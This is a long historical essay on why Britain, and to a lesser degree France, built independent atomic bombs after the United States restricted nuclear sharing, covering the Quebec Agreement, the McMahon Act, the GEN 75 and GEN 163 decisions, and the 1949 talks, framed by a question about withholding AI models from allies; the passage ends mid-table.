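# British and French independent nuclear programs as responses to American refusal to share, and what they suggest about withholding AI from allies

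## The wartime partnership and the 1946 law that ended it

The United States, Britain and Canada worked together on the atomic bomb during the Second World War. In August 1946, President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, better known as the McMahon Act, which made it a crime to share atomic information with any other country, including Britain. Britain tested its own bomb in October 1952, and France tested one in February 1960. Some historians hold that Britain, and to a lesser degree France, built bombs because the United States would not share. Others think both governments wanted a bomb anyway, and that American policy mainly affected how long it took and what it cost.

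In June 2026 Washington barred all foreign nationals from two American artificial intelligence (AI) models for 18 days, and allies had to consider what they would do if such a ban lasted. The nuclear record offers some evidence on how allies respond when the United States refuses to share, though it is messier than short accounts suggest.

### Why the material is the hard part

An atomic bomb works by a chain reaction in which splitting atoms release neutrons that split more atoms, all in a tiny fraction of a second. Very few substances can do this. The two that matter, highly enriched uranium and plutonium, are called fissile material, and neither can be mined ready for use.

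Only about one part in 140 of ordinary uranium is uranium-235, the explosive kind. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which is so similar that the MAUD Committee (1941), a British panel of senior scientists, called extracting the uranium-235 "a matter of great difficulty". An enrichment plant has to exploit a very slight difference in weight, repeating the process many times. Nuclear reactors make plutonium from some of the uranium-238 in their fuel, and a chemical plant then has to extract it from the used fuel, which is dangerously radioactive. Both routes call for heavy industry on a scale that few countries could manage in the 1940s.

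The idea of the bomb, by contrast, was never much of a secret. The physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls noted in the *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum* of March 1940 that "all the theoretical data bearing on this problem are published". The MAUD Committee thought its own line of work would occur to "any capable physicist". Most of the expected expense was for production. Vannevar Bush, the engineer who directed American wartime research, estimated in his *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs* (December 1942) that the whole program would cost around $400 million, including about $280 million for plants to make fissile material and the heavy water that some reactors need. A country that wants to slow others down therefore gains little from guarding the idea compared with guarding how the plants are built and run and what they produce.

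### From Birmingham to Quebec

Frisch and Peierls were refugees from Nazism at the University of Birmingham. As enemy aliens they lacked clearance for secret radar work, so they worked on uranium instead. They estimated that about a pound of uranium-235 would make a bomb as powerful as 1,000 tons of dynamite. *Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (2024) finds that the amount was far too low but the analysis was fundamentally sound. They wanted Britain to build the bomb because they feared German physicists might build one. No shelter would protect a population against it, they wrote, and "the most effective reply would be a counter-threat with a similar bomb". They wanted production to start even if Britain never meant to attack anyone with the bomb, so their argument for owning one did not depend on American policy.

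The government set up the MAUD Committee to check the claim. In July 1941 the committee reported that a bomb was feasible, that the material for the first one could be ready by the end of 1943, and that a separation plant would cost about £5 million. It added that the work would not be wasted if the war ended first, since "no nation would care to risk being caught without" such a weapon. It also wanted more collaboration with the Americans. By September Churchill and the chiefs of staff had accepted the recommendation. Andrew Brown points out in *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation* that this made Britain the first state to decide to acquire an atomic bomb. The project took the cover name Tube Alloys.

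The Americans were behind the British at this point. The chairman of their uranium committee had locked the British reports in a safe, and Mark Oliphant, a Birmingham physicist, had to fly over in August 1941 and press the case with American scientists in person. *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the American program, credits the MAUD report with helping the program overcome its slow start. In October Roosevelt wrote to Churchill proposing that the two countries coordinate their efforts or even run them jointly.

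Churchill took until December to answer and then offered little beyond general goodwill. In Brown's account, the British believed they were ahead in the science and failed to see that they could not afford the factories. They were also reluctant to depend on anyone. Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, had warned that however much he trusted his neighbor, he was "very much averse to putting myself completely at his mercy".

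The British lead did not last. By the summer of 1942 Britain could not spare the steel or skilled men for even a pilot separation plant. Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge, told Churchill that the country's pioneering work was "a dwindling asset" and that Britain should trade on it quickly. By then the Americans had lost interest in an exchange. James Conant, the president of Harvard and Bush's close colleague, argued against sharing in a letter of December 1942, discussed in Alex Wellerstein's *Conant on the Role of the British in the Manhattan Project* (2012). Conant held that the only reason for allies to exchange military secrets was to win the war they were fighting. He reasoned that teaching Britain how to produce fissile material would not help, because Britain was not producing any. He expected that Canada might withhold heavy water and uranium ore in return, but judged that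 the United States could cope.

Roosevelt agreed that month to restrict the exchange. Information on plutonium, heavy water production and the design of the bomb stopped flowing. In February 1943 Churchill complained, in *Prime Minister Churchill to the President's Special Assistant (Hopkins)*, that the American War Department kept asking about British experiments "while refusing altogether any information about theirs".

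This earlier refusal lasted about eight months. In response, Tube Alloys officials estimated that building a bomb without American help would require a uranium separation plant costing up to £50 million, and that the whole project would need about 20,000 workers and half a million tons of steel. They then unanimously advised trying again to persuade Washington.

Churchill made the attempt and largely succeeded. He and Roosevelt signed the *Quebec Agreement* (1943) on 19 August. Its five clauses came to this:

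1. Neither country would ever use the bomb against the other.
2. Neither would use it against anyone else without the other's consent.
3. Neither would give information about it to third parties without the other's consent. (This shut out France, among others.)
4. The American president would decide what share Britain got of any post-war industrial or commercial benefits, and Churchill gave up any claim beyond what the president thought fair.
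5. A Combined Policy Committee in Washington, with three American members, two British and one Canadian, would agree the program of work, allocate scarce materials and settle disputes.

The fifth clause also set uneven rules for sharing information. Committee members and their immediate technical advisers could discuss everything. Scientists could exchange research freely with colleagues in the other country who worked on the same part of the problem. For the design, construction and operation of large plants, though, the two leaders promised only "ad hoc arrangements" aimed at finishing the bomb quickly.

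Fissile material comes from large plants, so this part mattered most. Robert Norris, a biographer of General Leslie Groves, who headed the Manhattan Project, argues in a comment on Wellerstein's article that the wording gave Groves what he needed to keep the British at a distance. British scientists did important work on the bomb at Los Alamos and learned a lot about plutonium there. But Groves kept them almost entirely out of Hanford, where reactors produced it; James Chadwick, who led the British mission, visited once. Groves also let the joint British and Canadian laboratory in Montreal see data from American research reactors, but nothing from Hanford and nothing on separating plutonium. Britain therefore ended the war knowing much more about the bomb than about the plants that made its fissile material.

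Conant's worry about secrecy turned out to be justified. Klaus Fuchs, a member of the British team at Los Alamos, was passing what he learned to the Soviet Union.

### A promise in a drawer

Churchill wanted an Anglo-American atomic monopoly that would win the war and then secure the peace, according to OSTI, the scientific information office of the US Department of Energy. He got a written promise of something close to it in September 1944, when he and Roosevelt initialed an aide-mémoire, a short record of their conversation, at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, New York. Under it, the two countries would collaborate fully for "military and commercial purposes" after the defeat of Japan, "unless and until terminated by joint agreement".

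It was a very weak commitment by the United States. No legislature had approved it, and hardly anyone knew it existed. A note on the British copy records that Admiral Leahy, the president's chief of staff, received a copy to hand to Cherwell, so Brown slightly overstates the secrecy in writing that Roosevelt never disclosed it to any member of his government. Bush had some idea of what was happening, and wrote in a *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944) that he was "much disturbed" to find the president settling post-war relations with Churchill without his own advisers. After Roosevelt died in April 1945, American officials had no authenticated text of the promise and had to ask London for one. Churchill enclosed a photograph of the document in *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*. It shows the date 18 September, corrected in the margin to the 19th.

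In November 1945 Harry Truman, the new president, renewed the promise in vaguer words when he signed a memorandum with the prime ministers of Britain and Canada calling for "full and effective cooperation" on atomic energy. *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, a State Department summary by Arneson, recounts the quarrel that followed over what the phrase meant. Clement Attlee, the British prime minister, argued that Britain had given up its own projects during the war and was entitled to help in restarting them. Truman answered that the phrase covered only basic science and that he had never promised to help Britain build a plutonium reactor. American officials also disliked the idea of such reactors in a country so exposed to attack. The talks in the Combined Policy Committee broke down in the spring of 1946. The White House was therefore already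 refusing the help Britain most wanted before Congress passed the 1946 law.

### What Congress forbade

Congress mostly debated whether soldiers or civilians should run atomic energy at home. Senator Brien McMahon introduced his bill in December 1945 as the civilian alternative to one that the army had helped to draft, and many of the Manhattan Project's scientists supported it. The early version was fairly open. According to *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, it left basic science free and restricted only the related technical information, a line that proved hard to draw. Then in February 1946 news broke of a Soviet spy ring in Canada that included Alan Nunn May, a British physicist from the Montreal laboratory. Brown notes that the title of the bill's section 10 soon changed from "Dissemination of Information" to "Control of Information". According to *The McMahon Bill*, the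 Senate passed the bill on 1 June and the House on 20 July. Truman signed it on 1 August.

Section 10 of the U.S. *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* created a legal category called restricted data, covering all information on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissile material, and using fissile material to generate power. The new civilian Atomic Energy Commission could release whatever it thought safe to publish. Everything else was automatically restricted, including most of what anyone would need for a civilian power industry.

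The 1946 law set heavy penalties for communicating restricted data. It allowed death or life imprisonment only where the offender intended to injure the United States and the jury recommended the sentence, so Brown overstates the law in writing that communicating such data was "punishable by death". Someone who passed on data to give an advantage to "any foreign nation" faced up to twenty years in prison and a $20,000 fine. The maximum was ten years and $10,000 for someone who merely had reason to believe the data would have that effect. The words "any foreign nation" made no exception for allies, so an American engineer who helped the British out of friendship risked prison.

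The 1946 act restricted materials as well as information. Section 5 made it unlawful to export fissile material or to take part "directly or indirectly" in producing it abroad, and it barred the Commission from supplying any to foreign governments. Raw uranium could be exported under license unless the Commission thought the shipment would harm American defense. Section 6 did not authorize exporting weapons.

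The Act allowed exchange to resume in two ways. Under section 10, exchange on industrial uses could resume once Congress declared, by joint resolution, that "effective and enforceable international safeguards" against military use were in place. That depended on United Nations talks with the Soviet Union, which produced no agreement. Under section 8, a later treaty, or a later agreement that Congress approved, could override the Act. The wartime agreements did not qualify because they predated the Act and neither the Senate nor Congress had approved them. Congress first relaxed the rules in October 1951, when *Public Law 235* (1951) allowed certain restricted data to be shared with other nations, subject to a decision by the president. The safeguards condition remains in the U.S. Code, with an exception for exchanges that another section authorizes.

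Most members of Congress did not know that they were overriding a promise. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the new Commission, heard an oral summary of the Quebec Agreement only in May 1947, nine months after the Act became law, and Churchill did not make the text public until 1954. A better-informed Congress might still not have exempted Britain, because the agreement also gave London a veto over the use of American bombs, which few senators would have liked.

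### Four things a leader can refuse

Refusal can take several forms, and the British and French cases look quite different depending on which form had the most effect. One is withholding information, as Groves did with Hanford and Congress did with section 10. An ally with good scientists can usually work out what it has not been told, but doing so takes time and money.

Withholding materials is harder to get around, because the ally must then build its own reactors or enrichment plants. In 1946 Britain had plenty of raw uranium but lacked plutonium and the plants to make it. Arneson records that from July Britain received half of all new ore, far more than it could use, while the American program ran short.

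Even an ally with capable physicists might not build reactors if it could buy a finished bomb or count on receiving one in wartime. American law ruled out such a sale in 1946.

A leader can also refuse to give a reliable promise of protection, which is a separate matter from the McMahon Act. Even during the war, British officials feared that the Americans might go home afterwards, as they had after 1918, and leave Britain to face the Soviet Union alone. Full access to Hanford would not have removed that fear. A firm alliance might have eased it even if the Americans had shared no blueprints, but it might not have, because a promise to risk one's own cities for another country's is hard to believe however firmly a president makes it.

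The main events from 1940 to 1963 were these:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 1940 | Frisch and Peierls write their memorandum |
| July 1941 | The MAUD Committee recommends that Britain build a bomb |
| October 1941 | Roosevelt proposes a joint effort; Britain responds coolly |
| December 1942 | Roosevelt agrees to restrict exchange with Britain |
| 19 August 1943 | Roosevelt and Churchill sign the Quebec Agreement |
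| 19 September 1944 | Roosevelt and Churchill initial the Hyde Park aide-mémoire |
| 1 August 1946 | Truman signs the McMahon Act |
| 8 January 1947 | British ministers secretly decide to build a bomb |
| 7 January 1948 | A looser arrangement, the modus vivendi, replaces the Quebec Agreement |
| August 1949 | The Soviet Union tests its first bomb |
| 30 October 1951 | Congress permits limited exchange of restricted data |
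| 3 October 1952 | Britain tests its first bomb |
| 3 July 1958 | The United States and Britain sign the Mutual Defence Agreement, which restores nuclear cooperation |
| 13 February 1960 | France tests its first bomb |
| December 1962 | At Nassau, President Kennedy agrees to supply Britain with Polaris missiles |
| April 1963 | The two governments sign the Polaris Sales Agreement |

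## The case that American refusal made Britain build its own bomb

Five months after Truman signed the McMahon Act, Attlee and five of his ministers secretly agreed to develop atomic weapons. Many British accounts treat that decision as a consequence of the Act and of earlier American refusals. Margaret Gowing made the classic statement of this view in 1974 in *Independence and Deterrence*, the official history commissioned by the UK Atomic Energy Authority. She wrote that if Britain wanted to be sure that an atomic deterrent covered it, it had "no option" but to make one. *What's the Context?* (2022), an essay on the British government's history blog, quotes her judgment and agrees. It calls such decisions "impossible not to take", even though ministers were defying their closest ally and spending money they did not have.

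### Attlee asks, and Truman declines

Attlee first appealed to Truman on 8 August 1945, two days after Hiroshima, writing as one of two "heads of the Governments which have control of this great force". Later that month he sent a memorandum to GEN 75, the secret Cabinet committee he had just set up on atomic energy, saying that the answer to an atomic bomb on London was "an atomic bomb on another great city". He also hoped for international control, and he wrote to Truman again to argue that the bomb demanded a new view of national interests. Truman replied politely but with very little substance.

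By 15 April 1946 the Combined Policy Committee had deadlocked over the November promise of "full and effective cooperation", and Attlee sent Truman a long message the next day. In *Control of Atomic Weapons*, a newspaper extract from his 1950s memoirs, Truman wrote that the British thought that until the United Nations could control atomic energy effectively, the United States should either make atomic weapons available to them or at least supply the data they needed to start their own production.

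Truman refused on 20 April. He disputed what he had signed and also gave a diplomatic reason. The three governments had publicly asked the United Nations to take up the control of atomic energy the day before they signed the November memorandum, and he did not want anyone to say that they had agreed the next morning to help Britain build an atomic plant. He added that such help would be "exceedingly unwise" from Britain's standpoint as well as America's.

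Attlee urged Mackenzie King, the Canadian prime minister, to take a strong line on the disputed phrase, but King declined, according to a letter in US State Department files. *Minutes of Meeting of Prime Ministers* (1946), published by the Australian foreign ministry (DFAT), shows that on 3 May Attlee asked Commonwealth leaders not to disclose that they had discussed atomic energy. He was anxious about the "delicate negotiations" with Washington.

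Attlee sent Truman his last long appeal on 7 June. He wrote that British scientists had joined the American project "in the confident belief" that what they learned there would be freely available to Britain, which had concentrated on radar and jet engines in the meantime. He added that the two countries still shared control of uranium ore, which suited the Americans, and asked why they should stop pooling information. Truman held back a reply until Congress had acted, and by then the law ruled out the sharing Attlee wanted.

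The British chiefs of staff recommended acquiring an atomic bomb in July, while the Act was still a bill before Congress. The head of the Royal Air Force formally requested one on 9 August, eight days after Truman signed the Act. If the chiefs were reacting to anything American, it was more likely the refusal in April than the Act.

### What Bevin said, and when

The most famous words about the British bomb are Foreign Secretary Ernest Bevin's: "We've got to have the bloody Union Jack on top of it." Historians often quote them as marking Britain's decision to build the weapon. Brown places them in the January 1947 meeting, along with a more sober remark about an American monopoly. *What's the Context?* leaves a similar impression by citing the minutes of that meeting as the more measured record of Bevin's views.

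Bevin actually made the remark at a GEN 75 meeting on 25 October 1946. According to the British Academy's *Chronology*, the committee was discussing a uranium enrichment plant that would cost £30–40 million over five years. Hugh Dalton, the chancellor of the exchequer, and Stafford Cripps, the president of the Board of Trade, argued that the economy could not afford it. Bevin in effect overruled them, and the committee approved the plant. Neither Dalton nor Cripps attended the January meeting, so the quarrel over cost that provoked Bevin could not have happened there.

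The wording is less certain than the date. The British Academy's *The Nuclear Certificate* points out that nothing like it appears in the minutes. It comes from Michael Perrin, an official in the atomic program who was in the room and recalled it for a BBC documentary in September 1982, nearly 36 years later. Perrin said that Bevin arrived late, as his colleagues were about to reject the plant. Bevin told them he did not mind for himself, but he did not want any later foreign secretary to be "talked at" by an American secretary of state as James Byrnes had just talked at him.

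If Perrin remembered correctly, Bevin complained about being treated as a junior. American behavior provoked him, but he is not reported to have mentioned the McMahon Act, or even the Soviet Union. He was also defending a factory for fissile material, eleven weeks before the formal decision to use that material in a bomb.

### The meeting of 8 January 1947

By the end of November, Attlee no longer sounded as if he was waiting for an answer. He warned Bevin, who was in New York, not to give the Americans the impression that "we cannot get on without them ...".

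There was still a gap in the program. GEN 75 had approved plants to make fissile material, but no minister had authorized anyone to design a weapon. Lord Portal, the wartime head of the air force who now ran atomic production, raised the question in a note that the British Academy's *List of Documents and Illustrations* dates to 31 December 1946. He put three courses to ministers:

- Britain could decide not to develop an atomic weapon.
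- It could develop one through the ordinary machinery of the Ministry of Supply and the armed services.
- It could develop one under special arrangements designed to keep the work as secret as possible.

Sir Edward Bridges, the Cabinet secretary, briefed Attlee on 7 January. The next day Attlee convened a new committee, GEN 163, which met only this once. Its members were:

| Minister | Post |
|---|---|
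| Clement Attlee | Prime minister |
| Herbert Morrison | Lord president of the council |
| Ernest Bevin | Foreign secretary |
| A. V. Alexander | Minister of defence |
| Lord Addison | Dominions secretary |
| John Wilmot | Minister of supply |

Attlee left out Dalton and Cripps, the two men who had opposed the enrichment plant over its cost. *What's the Context?* calls their absence "no coincidence", which seems right. He also kept the matter from the full Cabinet.

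According to the minutes, Bevin said Britain "could not afford to acquiesce in an American monopoly" of the new development. He argued that other countries might well develop atomic weapons too, so Britain had to do the same unless an effective international system could prohibit them. The committee chose to proceed in secret and accepted Portal's proposal to put William Penney, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, in charge of designing the bomb. Penney did not hear of it until that May. Parliament was not told until May 1948, when Alexander mentioned atomic weapons in passing and declined to say more.

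### Why only a British weapon would do

The documents never set out the whole case in one place, but it is easy enough to assemble:

1. Only the threat of retaliation could deter an atomic attack on Britain.
2. The Soviet Union would probably acquire atomic bombs.
3. Britain could not count on the United States to supply it with bombs or to retaliate on its behalf.
4. No treaty obliged the United States to defend Britain.
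5. Therefore, only a British bomb could guarantee that an attacker would face retaliation.

Attlee had accepted the logic of retaliation in his memorandum of August 1945. An Admiralty study the following month estimated that an enemy might build 500 bombs in ten years of peace and that, because Britain was small and crowded, 50 of them could put it out of action overnight as the main base of the empire.

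Ministers knew that Moscow was interested in the bomb, although they did not know how much its spies had already learned. A British weapon would take about five years to produce, so in January 1947 ministers had to consider what the Soviet Union might have by 1952, even though it had no bomb yet. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, three years before Britain did.

Britain had some reason to doubt the Americans. Churchill had believed that his wartime agreements with Roosevelt amounted almost to "a military understanding between us and the mightiest power in the world", according to the Churchill Archive's *Churchill and Nuclear Weapons*. By 1947 Washington no longer honored those agreements in any form that London recognized, and nothing had replaced them. The North Atlantic Treaty came only in April 1949. In recollections published in 1961, Attlee said his main reason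 for building the bomb was that the United States could always become isolationist again. Britain, he said, "couldn't take risks" with its security while it tried to persuade the Americans otherwise.

 

This argument is persuasive, but it concerns protection much more than information. It is therefore fairly weak if "refusal" means only the McMahon Act, and strongest if it also includes the lack of a defense commitment.

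The effect of American refusal also depends on how much certainty a government demands. Gowing's judgment is conditional on Britain wanting to be *sure* of protection. Canada had been a partner in the same wartime project, the same law shut it out, and it had no treaty either, yet it did not build a bomb. Something besides American policy must explain why British ministers would not settle for probable protection.

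### Supply, trust and bargaining power

American refusal could have pushed Britain toward a bomb by cutting off a supply, by destroying trust, or by giving Britain a reason to become a partner worth sharing with again. A leader who wanted to prevent a British bomb would have needed a different remedy in each case.

If Britain built its own bomb because it couldn't get American ones, it would have relied on American weapons had they been available. The best evidence that it would have is Truman's summary of the British position in April 1946, which includes a request for either weapons or data. A government that asks for finished bombs is at least considering not building its own. But Truman was writing a decade later, and the passages he quotes from Attlee are about information and plants. In June Attlee reminded him that Britain had always made clear that its program would include "the construction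 of large-scale plants". Britain was mostly asking for help with a program it already intended to build, so the American refusal to help cannot explain why it intended to build one.

The evidence for a loss of trust is better. By British reckoning, Roosevelt's promise at Hyde Park had lasted less than two years and Truman's five months. *The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Douglas) to the Secretary of State*, a telegram of June 1947, reports Bevin's candid remark that people in London felt the Americans had not observed the Quebec and Hyde Park arrangements. Churchill called the McMahon Act a "breach of faith", though he blamed Attlee for it more than the Americans. Such distrust would have made even an offer of finished weapons less attractive, since a later president or Congress could withdraw it. But Bevin made his remark five months after the decision it might explain, and in a conversation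 about commercial atomic power.

There is also some evidence that Britain built a bomb to regain American cooperation. Six days before GEN 163 met, according to the National Archives' *Cabinet Minutes* (1947), Bevin told the Cabinet that he had "nothing to bargain with", meaning no credits, coal or goods, though he was talking about foreign affairs in general. Later in 1947 the British diplomat Roger Makins was still asking for "full and effective cooperation", beginning with an exchange of personnel, according to US State Department papers. The bomb did eventually help. In 1954 Congress allowed a fuller exchange with countries that had acquired advanced atomic knowledge on their own, and the Churchill Archive describes Churchill using the 1952 test to press for the change. But this does not prove that ministers had that advantage in mind in 1947.

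Bevin's recorded argument at GEN 163 fits best with the loss of trust, if trust broadly means a willingness to depend on someone. He objected to the monopoly itself. Even if the Americans had lent Britain a dozen bombs, they would still have been the only people able to make them, so his objection would still have applied. He is not recorded as saying anything about winning back American cooperation.

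### A reason or an excuse?

A sceptic could accept all of this and still argue that ministers already wanted the bomb, and that American refusal gave them a respectable reason to build it. When Churchill told Parliament in November 1945 that he took it as agreed that "we should make atomic bombs", nobody challenged him. The next month, well before Truman's refusal, GEN 75 approved a reactor to make plutonium. Roitto (2015), in *Dissenting Visions*, goes further and argues that Attlee's government pursued secret cooperation with the Americans in order to gain the bomb, which would make the appeals to Truman part of the weapons program from the start.

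Gowing's own account gives sceptics considerable support. She wrote that the decision had "emerged" from a body of general assumptions and was not a response to an immediate military threat. She traced it to a "fundamental and almost instinctive" feeling that Britain had to deter an atomic enemy and that a great power must acquire every major new weapon. This is compatible with her remark that Britain had no option. Ministers insisted on guaranteed protection because of this instinct, and American policy meant they could not get it from anyone else. But her account does not establish that American refusal alone led to the decision.

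A change of plan after the American refusal would be one kind of evidence that the refusal was a reason for the British program and not an excuse. If refusal drove the program, officials should have enlarged or hurried it after April or August 1946, and earlier papers should treat a British bomb as only one possibility. The record is mixed. In the US State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* from 1945, the British announced a research establishment to cover all aspects of atomic energy, but James Chadwick said the government had not yet settled its policy on production. It settled much of that policy in December 1945, before the refusal.

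It would also help to know what would have persuaded ministers to stop. If they were building a bomb because the United States would not share, they should have been willing to reconsider if it relented. The condition Bevin gave on 8 January was an effective international ban. He did not say that Britain could do without the weapon if Congress repealed the McMahon Act, which supports the sceptic, although a short official minute may leave out a lot.

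The most decisive evidence would be Britain's answer to a firm American offer to supply weapons if Britain gave up producing its own. The two governments came closest to a joint program after the Soviet test of August 1949, when Britain pressed for complete collaboration, including on weapons. American officials were still divided when Klaus Fuchs was exposed as a spy in February 1950, and according to Brown, his exposure ended what little chance there had been.

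## The case that Britain would have built a bomb anyway

Historians who think Britain would have built a bomb whatever the Americans did usually cite the timing first. British officials had been preparing to make plutonium for almost a year when Truman signed the McMahon Act in August 1946.

Some of the groundwork was laid even earlier. In November 1944 James Chadwick, John Cockcroft and other senior British scientists met in Washington and drew up a plan for an atomic research establishment in Britain, which GEN 75 endorsed in September 1945. The same month, according to Brown, the British began contingency plans for producing plutonium. On 18 December the committee approved a production reactor "with the highest urgency and importance", but it postponed a decision on a second because labor and materials were scarce. Planners had estimated that about £20 million would buy a reactor and separation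 plant with enough output for fifteen bombs a year. Their use of bombs to measure output suggests that the program was meant for weapons rather than power stations.

Britain's assumption that it would build a bomb was already in place while London still had good reason to expect American help. The chiefs of staff asked for bombs at the turn of 1946, well before Truman turned Attlee down in April. Their July recommendation, which the Cabinet's defense committee accepted on the 22nd, repeated that request. Politicians outside the government took a British bomb for granted too. Churchill spoke in Parliament about making atomic bombs in November 1945, the month Truman promised cooperation, and no one challenged him.

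By the following spring the work was well under way. At the Commonwealth meeting of 3 May 1946, whose minutes DFAT published, Lord Portal reported that the production organization had opened its headquarters at Risley in Lancashire. Engineers were designing a uranium metal factory near Preston, which he hoped would start up in September 1947, and officials had begun to consider where to put the reactor. Truman had refused help only thirteen days earlier, too recently to explain this work. Attlee told the same meeting that he still hoped for a full exchange of information with the Americans, so he was pursuing American help and a British program at the same time.

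The British program may itself have contributed to the American refusal to share. Arneson, the State Department official who handled atomic energy, recalled that Britain's announcement of its plans for large reactors made American negotiators doubt whether they should share information that would help to build them.

The dates are weaker evidence than they seem, because the McMahon Act was not the first American refusal. The scientists who met in Washington in 1944 belonged to a mission that Groves had kept almost entirely out of Hanford, which could have persuaded them that Britain needed its own plutonium plants. However, the MAUD Committee had recommended a British bomb in 1941, before the Americans had refused anything.

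The other difficulty is that GEN 75 decided in 1945 to build a reactor, which would give Britain the ability to make bombs, but had not yet decided to make them. The British told the Americans that their plutonium was for research and "eventual industrial or military application". Ministers could have built the plants, stored the plutonium and stopped there. Specialists call this position latency, meaning that a country has the people, plant and materials to build a weapon quickly but has not built one.

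### An "atomic bias"

*What's the Context?* quotes the historian Peter Hennessy, who detected an "atomic bias" in all the deliberations of GEN 75, the group of ministers that Attlee called the "Atom Bomb Committee". The ministers leaned toward a bomb long before anyone asked them to decide on one. They discussed which ministry should run the work, who should take charge and how many reactors the country could afford, and each answer made a British bomb easier to build. They hardly discussed whether Britain should have one.

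Secrecy strengthened the bias, because GEN 75 did not report its discussions to the full Cabinet and some ministers may not have known that it existed. The physicist Patrick Blackett did send the committee a paper arguing forcefully against acquiring atomic bombs. The Foreign Office called his ideas "dangerous and misleading rubbish", chiefly because he described the Soviet Union as peace-loving and the United States as the likely aggressor. Ministers could reject that view of the Cold War without considering his case against the bomb.

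If Perrin's story is right, the bias had limits, because ministers determined to build a bomb whatever it cost would not have needed Bevin to rescue the enrichment plant. But they had already approved a reactor, so rejecting the plant would have left them with the cheaper of the two routes to a weapon.

Attlee's position was fairly clear by the end of 1946. *The collapse and resurrection of the Anglo-American nuclear relationship, 1945-1958* (Holmes, 2016) draws on the minutes of a GEN 75 meeting on 16 December, at which Attlee said that he mainly wanted a satisfactory system of international control, but that if it failed Britain would not "acquiesce in an American monopoly". Bevin's famous argument at GEN 163 three weeks later therefore followed an established line. There was also concern at the December meeting that backing international control might spoil Britain's chances of "special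 privileges from the Americans". Four months after the McMahon Act, Attlee's committee still hoped for American help but had not made its plans depend on it.

### Reasons that did not depend on Washington

Ministers had several motives that no American concession on information would have removed. One was to preserve Britain's international standing. In May 1947 Bevin told the Commons that the government did not accept that Britain had "ceased to be a great power". Gowing thought that British leaders saw atomic weapons as a sign of the scientific superiority on which Britain, short of soldiers, had to rely. Holmes adds that a bomb looked like an affordable way to stay at "the top table".

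John Baylis and Kristan Stoddart put beliefs, culture and identity at the center of their history *The British Nuclear Experience* (2015). They argue that the decision came from deep-rooted British ideas about politics and strategy, and that leaders kept believing the future would resemble the past. This helps explain why a government that was running out of dollars and coal committed to a weapon it could not have for five years. But a historian can trace almost any decision back to a belief once it has happened. Canada offers a partial check, because Canadians did not think of their country as a great power. In 1949 its chief negotiator on technical matters, C. J. Mackenzie, wanted full cooperation with the Americans in everything except weapons, in which Canada had no interest.

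Britain would also have faced a Soviet threat whatever Congress decided about sharing nuclear information. *What's the Context?* describes Bevin's hostile negotiations with Moscow over peace terms, regional influence and resources, and notes that ministers set up a committee on communist subversion two days before GEN 163 met. Britain's fear of American isolation did depend on US policy, but more on troops and treaties than on whether the US shared weapon designs.

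Ministers also wanted atomic research to help British industry recover, and early in 1947 a coal shortage forced factories to stop work. Atomic power requires reactors, so even a purely civilian program would have brought Britain much closer to a bomb.

In *The Nuclear Certificate*, published by the British Academy, Hennessy lists further reasons that built up over six decades. A British bomb might help Britain restrain the United States in a crisis, and giving it up would leave France as the only nuclear power in western Europe. Both reasons would have applied even if the United States had shared generously. But they explain why Britain kept its bomb better than why it started building one, since there was no French bomb in 1947.

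### The limited exchange of 1948

What would British ministers have done if the Americans had shared? The two governments came near to finding out twice.

In January 1948 Britain, Canada and the United States replaced the Quebec Agreement with a looser arrangement called a *modus vivendi*, or working compromise. The Americans wanted it mainly for the uranium. Arneson lists among their aims a satisfactory share of the ore from the Belgian Congo and access to the stockpile that had built up in Britain. They got most of what they wanted. Britain also lost the veto over the use of American bombs that Churchill had won at Quebec.

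In return, the Americans agreed to exchange information in nine broad areas, as far as their law allowed. Hewlett and Duncan's *Atomic Shield*, the official history of the US Atomic Energy Commission, explains that each topic within an area needed separate approval from the Combined Policy Committee. In September 1949 Cockcroft, by then head of Britain's atomic research establishment at Harwell, reviewed the results and complained that exchange in some of the approved areas had never begun.

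The arrangement did not slow the British weapons program. Donald Maclean, a diplomat at the British embassy, told the Combined Policy Committee that Britain was going to build atomic weapons, and Brown writes that sharing information on plutonium production then became controversial in Washington. This is weak evidence that Britain would have built a bomb anyway, because the Americans were offering neither bombs nor the plant designs that Britain most needed, so Britain had no reason to give anything up in return.

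### The integrated program of 1949

A far more revealing offer followed. On 14 July 1949 Truman invited leading members of Congress to Blair House to hear his plan for a closer atomic partnership. Senator Arthur Vandenberg thought the plan amounted to bailing out the British again, and asked whether the United States could make all the weapons and earmark some for Britain. Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, thought this completely unrealistic, but by December his own officials were proposing something quite close to it.

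The Soviet test changed the mood. American aircraft picked up its fallout in early September, and three-way talks opened in Washington on the 20th. The British began by asking for full exchange of information and a complete atomic program at home, perhaps with a shared test site. The State Department's *Minutes of the Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* (1949) record the British belief that Britain already had the resources and information to make and test weapons alone. This claim was useful in a negotiation, but it also turned out to be true. According to Hansard (1949), Attlee told the Commons in November that the talks had made good progress, although American officials had privately concluded at the end of September that they were going badly.

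Three Americans then spent two weeks in Britain to see what London might realistically give up. They reported that two production reactors were too far along to be worth stopping. A third could still be canceled, and the enrichment plant had made very little progress.

Carroll Wilson, general manager of the US Atomic Energy Commission, put the American case to the British on 2 December. Arneson (1949) sent them a written version, *The American Secretary of the Combined Policy Committee (Arneson) to the British*. Wilson argued that weapons plants in Britain would absorb its few leading experts for years, while in the United States their ideas could quickly improve a large stockpile. He acknowledged that having them work there "would necessarily curtail the weapons effort proposed for the next few years" in Britain. Penney, who had come to Washington for the talks, agreed that the plan would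 be logical if the two countries were one.

London replied on 29 December. The two positions, as Hewlett and Duncan describe them, were surprisingly close:

| Issue | American position | British reply |
|---|---|---|
| Plants in Britain | Two reactors, chemical processing and research at Harwell | Two reactors and a low-enrichment plant, with freedom to vary the program within Britain's share of the ore |
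| Making weapons | Mainly in the United States, though Britain could make components if the joint effort did not suffer | A joint effort for the next three years, though Britain could keep developing weapons if it still sent enough staff to America |
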